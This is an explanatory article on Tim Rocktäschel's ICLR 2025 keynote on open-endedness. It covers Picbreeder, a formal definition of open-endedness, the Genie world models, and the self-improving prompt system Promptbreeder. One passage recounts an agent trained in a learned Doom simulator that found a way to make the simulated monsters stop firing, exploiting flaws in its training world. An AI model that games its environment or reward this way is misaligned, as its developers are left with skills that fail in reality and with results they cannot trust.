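# Tim Rocktäschel's ICLR 2025 keynote on open-endedness and automating innovation

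## What was the talk, and what record of it is there?

"Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation" was an invited talk by the computer scientist Tim Rocktäschel at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Singapore in April 2025. It was about how to reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that surpasses humans across a wide range of tasks. In the abstract, Rocktäschel argues that pursuing ASI requires moving away from optimizing systems for narrow objectives and towards open-endedness. A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. He adds that combining open-endedness with today's large AI models points towards automating innovation.

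The talk had one of the conference's main slots. Google Research (2025) and ICLR's own schedule both list it for Saturday 26 April, from 2 to 3 pm, in Hall 1 Apex, and ICLR's schedule also lists overflow rooms. AIhub's *#ICLR2025 social media round-up* (2025) gives the number of invited talks as 12, probably because ICLR's schedule lists each of the six speakers twice, the second time for the overflow rooms. Most of the listeners would have been specialists, since ICLR's field is deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and ELLIS (2025), a European network of AI researchers, ranks it among the leading AI conferences.

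At the time of the keynote, Rocktäschel was a director, principal scientist and leader of the Open-Endedness team at Google DeepMind. He was also a professor of AI at University College London (UCL), where he ran a research group called the DARK Lab (Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge). His biography for ICLR's *InvitedTalks 2025* (2025) lists his subjects as artificial general intelligence, open-endedness and self-improvement. Before DeepMind, he managed research at Meta AI and, as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He has since left DeepMind. His later biography for London Tech Week describes that job in the past tense and includes the ICLR keynote among his distinctions.

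Hughes, Dennis and colleagues had already published the abstract's central claim in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), arguing that any superhuman AI must be open-ended and that the ingredients for building open-ended AI were now in place. They presented the paper in July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the field's big meetings. Rocktäschel is the last of its eight authors.

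### An example of an open-ended process

*Embracing open-endedness in the pursuit of creative AI*, an introduction for general readers, starts from biological evolution, which has produced new forms of life for 3.5 billion years. Evolution has no target species at which it would be finished, and each new organism changes the conditions for the others. Flowering plants provided food for bees, and bees allowed more kinds of flowering plant to evolve. Science is similar, since the answer to one question tends to raise others that nobody could have asked before. By contrast, a program that learns to tell cats from dogs has nothing further to do once it sorts the pictures correctly.

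Researchers use the word "artifact" for anything an open-ended system produces, such as an animal, a theory, a computer program or a move in a game. An artifact has to be both novel and learnable for an observer, the person or system that has to make sense of it. Television static is novel because it never repeats a picture, but it contains nothing to learn, while the multiplication table is easy to learn and soon stops being novel.

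Different observers will also disagree about the same artifact. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2025), a reader's notes on the paper of that name, gives the example of a mouse, which may be unable to learn what a human can. An observer who has forgotten the earlier artifacts may also struggle to understand the next one.

### The abstract, claim by claim

The abstract, as it stands in ICLR's *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, runs to four sentences and about 130 words.

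Rocktäschel opens the abstract by claiming that the pursuit of ASI "requires" a shift away from narrow objective optimization. A narrow objective is a fixed target, such as the score in one video game or the share of photographs that a program labels correctly. To optimize is to adjust the program until it does as well as possible on that target. Much of machine learning works this way, so the claim is a large one. He doesn't argue for it in the abstract. The argument is in the 2024 paper, which uses the term "artificial superhuman intelligence" for what the abstract calls Artificial Superintelligence. He credits Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune with pioneering open-endedness in AI.

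Rocktäschel says he will next present his team's work on "large-scale foundation world models". A world model predicts how an environment changes in response to actions, so it can serve as a simulator. Given a picture of a corridor and the command "forward", for example, it produces the picture a step further on. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then reuse for many tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Rocktäschel writes that his team's world models can generate a wide variety of environments, which researchers can use to train more general and more robust agents (programs that act in pursuit of goals). An agent that has practised in only a few settings may fail in an unfamiliar one, and a model that generates new settings on demand would be one remedy. He does not say that agents trained this way had already beaten agents trained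 in ordinary simulators.

In the third sentence of the abstract, Rocktäschel writes that he will argue that the connection between open-endedness and foundation models "points towards automating ...". He does not explain the connection there, but the 2025 reader's notes give one explanation. The space of possible artifacts is huge and most of it is worthless, but foundation models have learned from their training some sense of what people find interesting, so they can steer the search. Edward Hughes, the first author of the 2024 paper, reasoned in the other direction in a 2025 talk, starting from the need for innovation. According to Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), he argued that an AI that does science has to innovate, and that automating innovation takes models that keep generating novelty and keep it learnable. Both sources are useful for understanding the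 thinking around the keynote, but neither is evidence of how Rocktäschel made the argument on stage.

He then says that the convergence is "already yielding practical results", and names three areas in which it has enabled "self-referential self-improvement loops" in large language models:

- Automated prompt engineering. A prompt is the instruction a user gives a language model, and small changes of wording can change how well the model does. In the automated version a program writes prompts, tests them and rewrites the better ones.
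- Automated red-teaming. Red-teaming means testing a model by searching for inputs that make it misbehave. Here a program does the searching.
- AI debate, a method in which two models argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides between them.

In a "self-referential" process, a system improves both its outputs and the procedure it uses to improve them. A prompt-writing program would qualify if it rewrote its own instructions for rewriting prompts as well as the prompts themselves. It is less obvious that the word fits the other two processes Rocktäschel lists, attacking language models and debate between models. A program can find increasingly successful attacks without improving its search method, and two models can debate under rules that never change. Rocktäschel applies the term to all three, and his abstract cites no system, paper or measurement that a reader could use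 to check the claim.

The abstract ends with its most cautious claim, that all this "hints at a future where AI drives its own discoveries". Rocktäschel does not say when that future might arrive or how much of the work people would still do.

### What survives of the talk

The known record of the keynote consists of its abstract, Rocktäschel's biography and the entries in the two schedules. Web searches, including of YouTube and the conference-video host SlidesLive, found no public recording, transcript, slides or attendee's notes. The searches did not cover Rocktäschel's personal website, which may have some of this material. The talk does not appear in the attendees' posts that AIhub collected from the conference.

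Even so, a recording may well exist. In ICLR's *Getting Started* (2025), a guide for attendees, the organisers promised to live-stream most events and make all recordings available about a month after the conference. Attendees would post questions in Rocket.Chat, a chat service that came with registration, and a moderator would choose some to put to the speaker, who could keep answering there for roughly an hour after the talk. If Rocktäschel took questions this way, a written record of them once existed, but only registered attendees had access to it.

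Anyone looking for notes on the keynote is likely to find notes on a different talk, which Rocktäschel gave with Jack Parker-Holder at an ICLR workshop on world models (*Keynote #3*). Parker-Holder was a colleague at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the 2024 paper. The talk was titled "Genie: generative interactive environments", and Genie is the company's family of world models. An attendee's record, *ICLR 2025 World Model Workshop Notes* (2026), follows the speakers from training agents on billions of simulated tasks to the first two versions of Genie. According to the notes, the speakers reported only "first signs of life" that their best agents could achieve goals inside environments a world model had generated, which is relevant to the cautious wording of the keynote abstract. The workshop talk very likely shared material with the keynote's part on world models, but the notes on it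 contain nothing about automated prompt engineering, red-teaming or debate. The notes also have an entry on open-endedness and foundation models, which is easy to mistake for the keynote but covers a third talk, also given at the workshop.

Rocktäschel was scheduled to give the lecture again on 2 July 2025, in the University of Stuttgart's *Distinguished Lecture Series* (2025), with the same title and abstract, word for word. No recording of that lecture has turned up either. His abstract for a 2025 meeting on open-ended learning, *Open-Endedness and World Models*, kept the sentences on superintelligence and world models but dropped everything after them, including the claim about innovation. The title also lost its last phrase, so he may have had a narrower talk in mind.

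The keynote developed from earlier talks. Rocktäschel (2024), in *Open-Endedness and General Intelligence*, a talk at Cambridge on 24 May 2024, planned to cover agents that set themselves problems and goals, world models that supply endless environments, and the uses of open-endedness methods. The summary for Imperial College London's *I-X Seminar*, which has the same title, describes the last of these as applying the methods to large language models "to develop AI that can improve itself". Most of the structure was therefore in place about a year before Singapore, but the framing changed. The Imperial summary refers to "increasingly capable and general AI" and doesn't mention superintelligence or automating innovation, whereas the April 2025 version has superintelligence in its first sentence and innovation in its title.

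The closest substitute in Rocktäschel's own words is a podcast interview from six months before the keynote, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Open-Ended AI* (4 October 2024). He discusses how to define open-endedness in AI systems and why what counts as interesting is subjective. The interview is good evidence of what he thought that autumn, but we can't tell from it what he chose to include in the hour-long talk in Singapore or what he had changed his mind about by then.

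### How far an abstract can be trusted

Speakers write abstracts in advance to describe what they intend to say, and when ICLR announced the keynotes, it said that titles and abstracts could change. Rocktäschel's abstract has the same four sentences in the announcement, the final schedule and the Stuttgart notice more than two months later. It is therefore safe to treat their exact wording as his considered position in 2025.

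The abstract may not be a reliable summary of what the audience heard, because speakers sometimes depart from their abstracts. According to one attendee, the opening keynote at the same conference had a title about safe and robust AI systems but was largely about how academic research can make an impact. Rocktäschel's abstract is also only about 130 words long, too short to cover most of an hour-long talk. It doesn't indicate which experiments he showed, how he divided his time between world models and self-improvement, what doubts he expressed or how he answered questions. He may also have discussed topics that the abstract leaves out, such as risk.

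## Why would superhuman intelligence need open-endedness?

The abstract's claim that ASI requires a shift away from narrow objectives goes back to work on evolutionary algorithms, programs that repeatedly vary a set of candidate solutions and keep the most promising. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two of the three researchers Rocktäschel credits with pioneering open-endedness in AI, worked on such programs. Much of their distrust of objectives came from watching people breed pictures on a website.

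### Picbreeder and the trouble with objectives

The website was Picbreeder, which Stanley created with his students. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), a visitor saw 15 similar images and clicked on one to get a new set of variations on it. Visitors could also publish a picture for others to continue from. In 2007 Stanley was trying to breed more aliens from an alien face another user had bred, when one of the variations looked like a car. "I was not trying to breed a car", he recalled in an article from the University of Central Florida. In slides for a workshop, Stanley pointed out that he would never have selected the alien if he had been looking for a car, because it did not look like one.

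In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) turned this kind of experience into a general hypothesis that the more ambitious an objective is, the less it helps a search reach it. A program with an objective keeps whatever has scored best so far. But the steps towards a difficult goal, which Lehman and Stanley call stepping stones, often look nothing like the goal, so the program discards them. If a program learning to make a two-legged robot walk gets a reward for how far the robot falls, it will perfect the long fall, which is a dead end. Their alternative, novelty search, rewards any behaviour that differs from earlier ones. After a few kinds of fall, the only way to do something new is to stay upright for a while. In several experiments, including one on randomly generated mazes, novelty search solved problems more often than searching directly for the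 solution did.

Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested the hypothesis in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. They took six images that people had bred on Picbreeder and ran the same algorithm with each image as a target, using a formula for resemblance to make the selections. They ran the program 20 times per target, for up to 30,000 generations each time. It reached the simplest image in 14 runs and never reached the three hardest. One of those three was a skull, which Picbreeder's users had bred in 74 generations, through pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Another was a warped pattern that had originally taken only five generations. When the program did reach an image, its encoding typically had two to four times as much structure as the original.

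Besides changing the goal, the experiment replaced human judgment with a formula that compares pixels, and the formula's crudeness might explain some of the failures. Woolley and Stanley reply that a more accurate formula would do worse, because it would give the skull's ancestors even lower scores for not looking like a skull. They add that people who come to Picbreeder wanting a particular image usually leave frustrated.

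A harder problem is that nobody had asked for a skull. The skull is famous because it turned up, along with many images that nobody remembers. Picbreeder is therefore good evidence that a search without a goal finds interesting things, but weak evidence that it would find any particular thing. Woolley and Stanley more or less accept this, and propose judging a search by the variety of what it discovers. That standard suits a picture website better than the pursuit of ASI. ASI is a particular goal, and such an ambitious one that, by Lehman and Stanley's own reasoning, aiming straight at it might be a mistake.

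### The formal definition

Novelty search rewards results only for being different. In a 2024 paper, Hughes, Rocktäschel and colleagues define open-endedness mathematically, requiring that what a system produces be both novel and something an observer can learn from.

An observer watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, where X_T is artifact number T. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer has a statistical model, written X̂_t, with which to predict later ones. The loss ℓ(X̂_t, X_T), or ℓ(t, T) for short, measures how far the prediction is from the real artifact, so a higher loss means a worse prediction. The symbol E stands for the average over any randomness in the artifacts, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there exists". The system is novel if

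∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, stop the observer's education at any time t and choose any later artifact T. Somewhere further on there is an artifact T′ that the observer would predict even less well. The system is learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀T > t′ > t : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

For a system to be learnable, an observer who has watched it until the later time t′ must predict the same artifact T better than one who stopped at t. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if it is both novel and learnable for that observer.

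The mathematics has no separate term for how interesting an artifact is, so observers express their interests through their choice of loss. For example, a research student who reads another laboratory's papers for their methods will not count a wrong guess about the font as an error. Observers must choose the loss without knowing the system, because otherwise they could make any system count as open-ended by choosing a loss that ignores what it produces.

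The following numbers are invented. They show an observer's expected loss when predicting the 10th, 20th and 30th artifacts after seeing either 5 or 8 artifacts.

| System | Loss on artifacts 10, 20, 30 after seeing 5 | Loss on the same artifacts after seeing 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Television static | 6, 6, 6 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Screen switched to random new channels | 4, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 8 |
| One laboratory's research papers | 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6 |

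Static is learnable but not novel. Each frame gives the observer a better idea of how often a dot is black or white, but frame 30 is no harder to predict than frame 10. The switched screen better fits the common description of static as endlessly new and impossible to learn from. Each channel has its own random pattern and the earlier channels give no clue to the next, so seeing three more artifacts doesn't reduce the observer's loss. The laboratory's papers are both novel and learnable, because later papers are harder to foresee from any given starting point and reading the earlier ones helps the observer predict them.

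The conditions have to hold for every artifact in an endless sequence, so a table can only illustrate them. Since no real observer watches forever, Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended up to some time horizon. They concede that their learnability condition is also strict, because a single artifact that fails to improve the observer's predictions violates it. They suggest a version that tolerates occasional setbacks.

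### Which systems pass

Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. They treat the successive strategies it learned by playing against itself as artifacts. Those strategies included winning moves that experts thought improbable. Experts who studied the strategies did better against AlphaGo, but further training produced new ones that could beat those experts again. Hughes and colleagues still call AlphaGo narrow, because what it learns about Go will not lead to a new medicine.

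Two other systems pass, but only for a limited time. AdA is an agent that learns in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. A person watching it train keeps seeing new abilities, but these start to level off after about a month. POET breeds simulated terrains together with the agents that have to cross them, and sometimes moves an agent from one terrain to another. This lets agents master terrains that direct training cannot teach them to cross, much as the alien led to the car. POET will stop producing anything new once its agents can cross every terrain it can generate.

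Hughes and colleagues conclude that the foundation models of 2024 are not open-ended. Developers typically trained them on fixed collections of data, and an observer who had learned the patterns in that data would eventually stop being surprised by the models' output. A person may never reach that point, because the data is so broad that people forget the beginning before they get to the end. Hughes and colleagues also mention two possible ways around this limit. Developers retrain their models on new data, some of it from the models' own interactions with people, and a model might combine ideas from its prompt in new ways if something outside the model checked the results. Their conclusion therefore applies to a model that answers from fixed training data, and not necessarily to systems that people might build around one.

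### Does ASI have to be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues argue that any ASI must be open-ended. ASI is by definition better than any human at a wide range of tasks, and people and societies gain knowledge and technology by inventing things without any final goal. A system that could not do this would be worse than people at one of the most important things they do, so it would not be superhuman.

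Much of this follows from the definition. If the "wide range of tasks" includes making discoveries, the premise already states that ASI makes discoveries. If it doesn't, a system could outperform everyone in every existing job and examination without inventing anything, and the conclusion fails. Hughes and colleagues could fairly answer that hardly anyone would call a system superhuman if it could not do research, and that spelling out this implicit requirement is useful. But then their conclusion would clarify what we mean by ASI and tell us little about how such systems must work.

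The formal definition also requires more than invention, because the surprises must never run out. A system could exceed every human scientist and still reach a limit. A defender can reply that people learn from the machine, as the Go players did, so a system that stopped improving might not stay ahead of them for good. This holds only if people can keep learning from it, which the definition of ASI doesn't guarantee.

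Hughes and colleagues themselves give a counterexample to the claim that any ASI must be open-ended to humans. They note that an average Go player will at some stage stop learning from AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, because its style has become too strange. AlphaZero then stops being open-ended for that player, even though it plays better than ever. Likewise, a general system whose discoveries nobody could follow would be superhuman but not open-ended for human observers. The claim is therefore too strong for every possible ASI. It works better as a specification for the kind of ASI that people could use and oversee, which is how they treat it when they turn to safety. Their definition allows any observer, so they could also keep the general claim by choosing a cleverer one, such as the ASI itself, but it would then no longer be a claim about humans.

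### Does building ASI mean giving up narrow objectives?

Even if every ASI turned out to be open-ended, its developers would not necessarily have to work in an open-ended way. A company might optimize a model for fixed scores and end up with a system that makes discoveries indefinitely. The abstract's claim that the pursuit of ASI "requires" a shift away from narrow objectives is about method, so it needs separate support.

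AlphaGo is an awkward case for this argument because DeepMind's program had a very narrow objective, winning at Go, yet it heads the list of open-ended systems. One possible reply is that self-play is special, because the opponent improves with every round and so the program always has a new problem to solve, even though the goal never changes. The rules of Go also determine who has won, while science has no such rules for judging progress. This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the claim by accepting that a narrow objective can drive an open-ended process in the right setting.

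The 2024 paper offers little support for the method claim either, because it mainly argues against relying on static data. Hughes and colleagues argue that training ever larger models on passively collected data will soon stop yielding improvements. Written records seldom show how people made their discoveries, so a system would have to learn this from experience, by forming and testing hypotheses. A program can gather its own experience while maximizing a fixed reward, as in reinforcement learning, which Hughes and colleagues include among their four routes to open-ended foundation models. The case against objectives themselves rests largely on work by Lehman and Stanley, whose experiments were small evolutionary searches that usually started from random material.

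### What the mathematics results of 2026 add

There is now much more evidence of how far AI can get when it has a target. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from what its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes as an internal frontier model. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

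*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, the model completely solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved roughly 6% of all the problems it attempted. Leech and colleagues count at least three results at the level of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

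This seems to count against the idea that ambitious objectives mislead, since the model was given some of the most ambitious objectives in mathematics and reached a good number of them. Lehman and Stanley's supporters can answer that the model could presumably draw on a great deal of published mathematics, much of which people had worked out for other purposes, just as Stanley could start from somebody else's alien. The program hunting for the skull had only random scribbles to start from. On this view, the stepping stones for some famous problems already existed, and a strong enough model could find a path across them. The results don't show whether the model could create new stepping stones for the problems it failed to solve.

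The release also didn't test whether the model can choose good problems, because people had posed the problems it worked on. Proving a conjecture takes invention, but somebody had already decided that the conjecture was worth proving. Choosing problems is central to the case for open-endedness. Air Street Press reported that Edward Hughes, in his 2025 talk, looked forward to AI that defines problems as well as solving them.

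The method claim depends largely on how OpenAI trained the model. If it mostly rewarded correct answers, optimizing objectives has taken AI to the frontier of mathematical research, and "requires" looks doubtful. The closest clue is an earlier OpenAI model that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that drew on reinforcement learning. In remarks that Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI's Noam Brown contrasted it with game-playing systems that master one domain and do little else.

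OpenAI may have trained the 2026 model differently. If it used a similar approach, Rocktäschel could say that such training is not narrow, since it covers many kinds of task. His claim would then depend mostly on the meaning of "narrow", and would amount to advice to train on a wide range of tasks. A lab can follow that advice with fixed rewards and no interest in open-endedness.

The release also raises the question of learnability. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so a computer can confirm these proofs without anybody understanding them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 sets of results "if and when" they understand them. Under the formal definition, the results are novel to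 mathematicians today, and whether they are learnable depends on how much the earlier papers help people follow the later ones.

Roberta Raileanu, who now leads the Open-Endedness team at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2026 talk that optimization still falls short of originality. According to Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), she said that the best AI research agents are good at varying and combining known methods, but stall on long projects while human experts keep improving. That claim is hard to maintain in mathematics after the October release. Her argument about objectives holds up better. She used move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, a winning move that no human would have played, to show what optimization can do once someone supplies the objective. In science, deciding what would count as progress is a large part of the work. Nobody in the 1800s could have reached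 the personal computer by improving the abacus, because the computer depended on the vacuum tube, which people invented to amplify radio signals.

Raileanu proposes a milder remedy than the abstract's wording suggests. She would keep reinforcement learning wherever progress can be measured, and add a wider search that also rewards novelty, diversity and interestingness. Nobody knows how to measure those qualities well, so for now she uses a language model to judge what people would find interesting. The search still maximizes a score, though, and a model that learned what counts as interesting from existing work might well have overlooked the vacuum tube as a part for a computer.

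## Can world models and self-improving systems automate innovation?

In the keynote's abstract, Rocktäschel bases his claim about innovation on two kinds of research. His team at Google DeepMind had built world models that could give agents an endless supply of places to practise, and he had also worked on language models that rewrite their own instructions. Working systems of both kinds existed by April 2025, so we can examine what they did and what people have built since.

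### How Genie learns a game from video

Developers usually train a world model on recordings that include the actions, such as which button a player pressed at each moment. The internet has a great deal of gameplay video, but the button presses are almost always missing. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, worked out how to do without them. Rocktäschel was one of the project's leaders. The team collected 55 million 16-second clips of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges, and filtered them down to 6.8 million, or about 30,000 hours. Training then involves three components:

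1. A tokenizer compresses each frame into a grid of codes from a vocabulary of 1,024, much as a mosaic-maker copies a picture with a limited stock of tiles.
2. An action model infers the missing button presses. One network looks at the frames so far and at the next frame, and has to describe the difference with one of only eight codes. Another network receives the earlier frames and the code, and tries to redraw the next frame. It can do this well only if the code captures the most important change, which in a platform game is often what the character did.
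3. A dynamics model, by far the largest component, predicts the next frame's codes from the earlier frames and the inferred action.

To play, a person supplies a starting picture, such as a photograph or pencil sketch, and picks one of the eight actions. The dynamics model predicts the codes for the next frame, the tokenizer turns them into a picture, and the person picks again. The actions are unlabelled, so a new player has to try them out, as with an unfamiliar game controller. Bruce and colleagues found that each action kept its meaning from one picture to the next. When they regenerated real clips with random actions instead of the inferred ones, the results resembled the originals less, which confirmed that the actions control the video.

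The finished model had 10.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It was still hard to use as a training ground because it produced only about one frame per second, sometimes generated unrealistic events, and could draw on only the last 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video.

### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024), the newest version when Rocktäschel spoke in Singapore, moved from flat platform games to three-dimensional scenes that a person or an agent controls with a keyboard and mouse. The model could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, though most published examples last 10 to 20 seconds. It could also correctly redraw things that had gone out of view. Playing in real time required a smaller version with poorer pictures. The team also published some failures, including a ghost that appears in a garden while the player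 does nothing.

Genie 3 followed in August 2025. According to the NeurIPS talk summary *Genie 3*, it runs in real time at 24 frames per second, stays consistent for minutes, and lets users type changes to the simulated world, such as different weather.

Google announced Genie 4, the current version, on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). It adds sound and more realistic physics, and uses Google's Gemini models to plan events. At first only selected testers could use it (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). Eligible subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan got access on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*), and developers got access the next day (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*).

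Progress has been uneven. *Genie 4*, Google DeepMind's current product page, lists around a minute of continuous interaction, less than Genie 3's several minutes. The company also warns that objects can shift or drift, particularly in longer sessions, and that interactions among several independent agents remain difficult to model.

### Do agents become more general in generated worlds?

Rocktäschel's abstract presents these models as a way to train more general and more robust agents. The published Genie experiments mostly concern something else.

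In the 2024 paper, Bruce and colleagues trained an agent from videos rather than in a generated world. The videos showed an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game that Genie had almost certainly never encountered in training. They used the action model to label each step with one of its eight codes, then trained the agent to predict which code the expert would choose. To translate the codes into buttons, they used a small set of recordings with real button presses. With as few as 200 of these expert samples, the agent scored as well as one trained entirely on real button presses. This is good evidence that the inferred actions are meaningful, and it could make ordinary video useful for training. The experiment did not test whether Genie's own worlds are good places to learn.

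Google DeepMind tested SIMA, an existing agent that follows written instructions in 3D games, in scenes generated by Genie 2. Parker-Holder and colleagues generated a clearing with a red door and a blue door and told SIMA to open each one. In other scenes, they told it to climb the stairs or go behind a house. The videos show it succeeding, but the team gave no success rates, and SIMA had learned its skills elsewhere. The team said the research was at an early stage. Google DeepMind later tested SIMA in Genie 3, which responded to SIMA's actions but received no information about the agent's goals, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*.

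In November 2025, seven months after the keynote, Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, a version of the agent built on Gemini. It reported that SIMA 2 had improved itself in newly generated Genie worlds, which is the closest thing to a result about training. Gemini sets the tasks and estimates how well the agent has done them. This goes beyond what anyone had shown with Genie 2, and it deals with a problem that world models leave open. Generated worlds have no built-in score, so something outside them has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

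To show that generated worlds make agents more *general*, though, researchers would need to train one agent in them and another for just as long in ordinary games, then compare the two in an environment new to both. Neither the Genie paper nor the Genie 2 announcement includes such a comparison, and Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page still lists worlds where agents learn new skills as a future application.

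There are reasons to expect that training agents inside world models could work, but it can also fail in a known way. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who popularised the term "world model" in 2018 according to Google's *Ask a Techspert*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned imitation of one scenario from the shooting game Doom. The agent could then play the real scenario. But in some versions it learned to move in a way that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing, which didn't work in the actual game. Similarly, an agent trained in a world model where objects drift may learn to rely on that drift.

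Even a perfect Genie would be some distance from automating innovation. It learns from video what usually happens when someone opens a door or walks through snow. An agent trained in the worlds it generates could become very capable, and a capable robot would be useful in a laboratory. But the agent could not discover in those worlds how an untested drug behaves, because nothing in the videos determines the answer.

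### Promptbreeder's loop

The abstract's second line of evidence, automated prompt engineering, is closer to invention. Rocktäschel almost certainly meant Promptbreeder, since he co-wrote the paper and its subtitle contains the abstract's phrase "self-referential self-improvement". *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) relates the system to Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Promptbreeder breeds instructions for a language model and selects them by test score instead of by visitors' taste.

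Each member of the population has two kinds of text. The task-prompts tell the model how to answer questions, and the mutation-prompt tells it how to rewrite a task-prompt. One of the mutation-prompts asks for a rewording that uses none of the original words, "there's a good chap". A run goes like this:

1. The researchers supply a one-line description of the problem, such as an instruction to solve a maths word problem and give the answer as a numeral. The language model combines it with randomly chosen mutation-prompts and "thinking styles" to write the first task-prompts, for a population of 50.
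2. The program pairs members at random and tests them on batches of 100 training questions.
3. In each pair, a mutated copy of the winner overwrites the loser.
4. This repeats for 20 to 30 generations.

If P is a task-prompt and M a mutation-prompt, the basic mutation is

P′ = LLM(M + P)

where the plus sign means joining the two texts and LLM means giving the result to the language model. So far this is ordinary evolution with a language model supplying the variations. The self-referential step applies the same operation to the mutation-prompt:

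M′ = LLM(H + M)

Here H is a fixed request to summarise and improve the instruction that follows. The program then uses M′ to rewrite a task-prompt, so a better way of rewriting can spread by producing better task-prompts. In one of the nine kinds of mutation, the program gives the model a list of prompts ordered from worst to best but says it runs from best to worst, because this made the new prompts more varied.

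Fernando and colleagues compared Promptbreeder with Plan-and-Solve, a hand-written prompt that has the model make a plan first, and with Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), an earlier program for writing prompts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Promptbreeder, APE and the improved version of Plan-and-Solve, all using Google's PaLM 2-L model without worked examples.

| Test | Plan-and-Solve | APE | Promptbreeder |
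|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 60.5 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 92.5 | 95.8 | 99.7 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 94.7 | 82.2 | 96.4 |
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 74.4 | 72.2 | 87.8 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 86.3 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 39.4 | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.3 | 67.3 | 85.4 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 50.1 | 38.4 | 71.8 |

Promptbreeder scored highest in every comparison in the table. OPRO, a rival system, came closer on GSM8K, with 80.2%, and an older OpenAI model with the Plan-and-Solve prompt did better on AddSub, with 92.2%. On a test of recognising hate speech, an evolved pair of prompts scored 89%, against 80% for a simple hand-written one.

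These results were strong for 2023, but current models mostly answer the same questions correctly without special prompts. Getting them also took a lot of trial and error. If the program tests both members of every pair in each generation, a run of 20 to 30 generations requires 100,000 to 150,000 practice answers, while the hand-written prompt requires none.

### What improves when the weights stay the same

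Promptbreeder never changes the language model's weights, the parameters that hold what it learned in training. After a run, PaLM 2-L answers one kind of question better when given the evolved prompts, but without them it would answer just as it did before.

The winning prompts suggest that much of the improvement came from getting the model to use abilities it already had. The best GSM8K prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION", which can't have taught the model any maths. On StrategyQA, APE scored 38.4%, though guessing should get about half the answers right. That score probably reflects some answers in the wrong format as well as bad reasoning, so a better prompt could raise it just by fixing the format.

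Fernando and colleagues treat the fixed weights as an advantage. They regard a prompt as a language model's program, so a model that rewrites its prompts is reprogramming itself. The method takes less computation than retraining, works on models whose weights are secret, and may achieve more with a stronger model. "Self-improvement" is a reasonable term for this, since we also say that people improve when they adopt better working habits. But those habits rely on a person's existing memory and talents, and someone else had to supply the equivalents in PaLM 2-L. The term also suggests that each improvement makes the next one easier, which Promptbreeder can achieve only within the limits of a model it cannot change.

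The self-reference is also limited. The request H and the procedure for pairing, testing and replacing prompts stay the same throughout. When Fernando and colleagues removed the self-referential operations one at a time, scores fell in nearly all cases, so the operations help. But the most valuable one, rewriting the problem description, happens only once, at the start, rather than in a loop.

### From prompts to programs

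Two systems announced within weeks of the keynote went further by evolving computer code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs each version through an automatic test and builds on the best. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues reported a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method used since 1969. AlphaEvolve also sped up some of the code used to train Gemini, which shortened training by 1%. This kind of self-improvement does extend to the model's weights, because a model helped to train its successor, but a 1% saving would have to recur many times to matter much.

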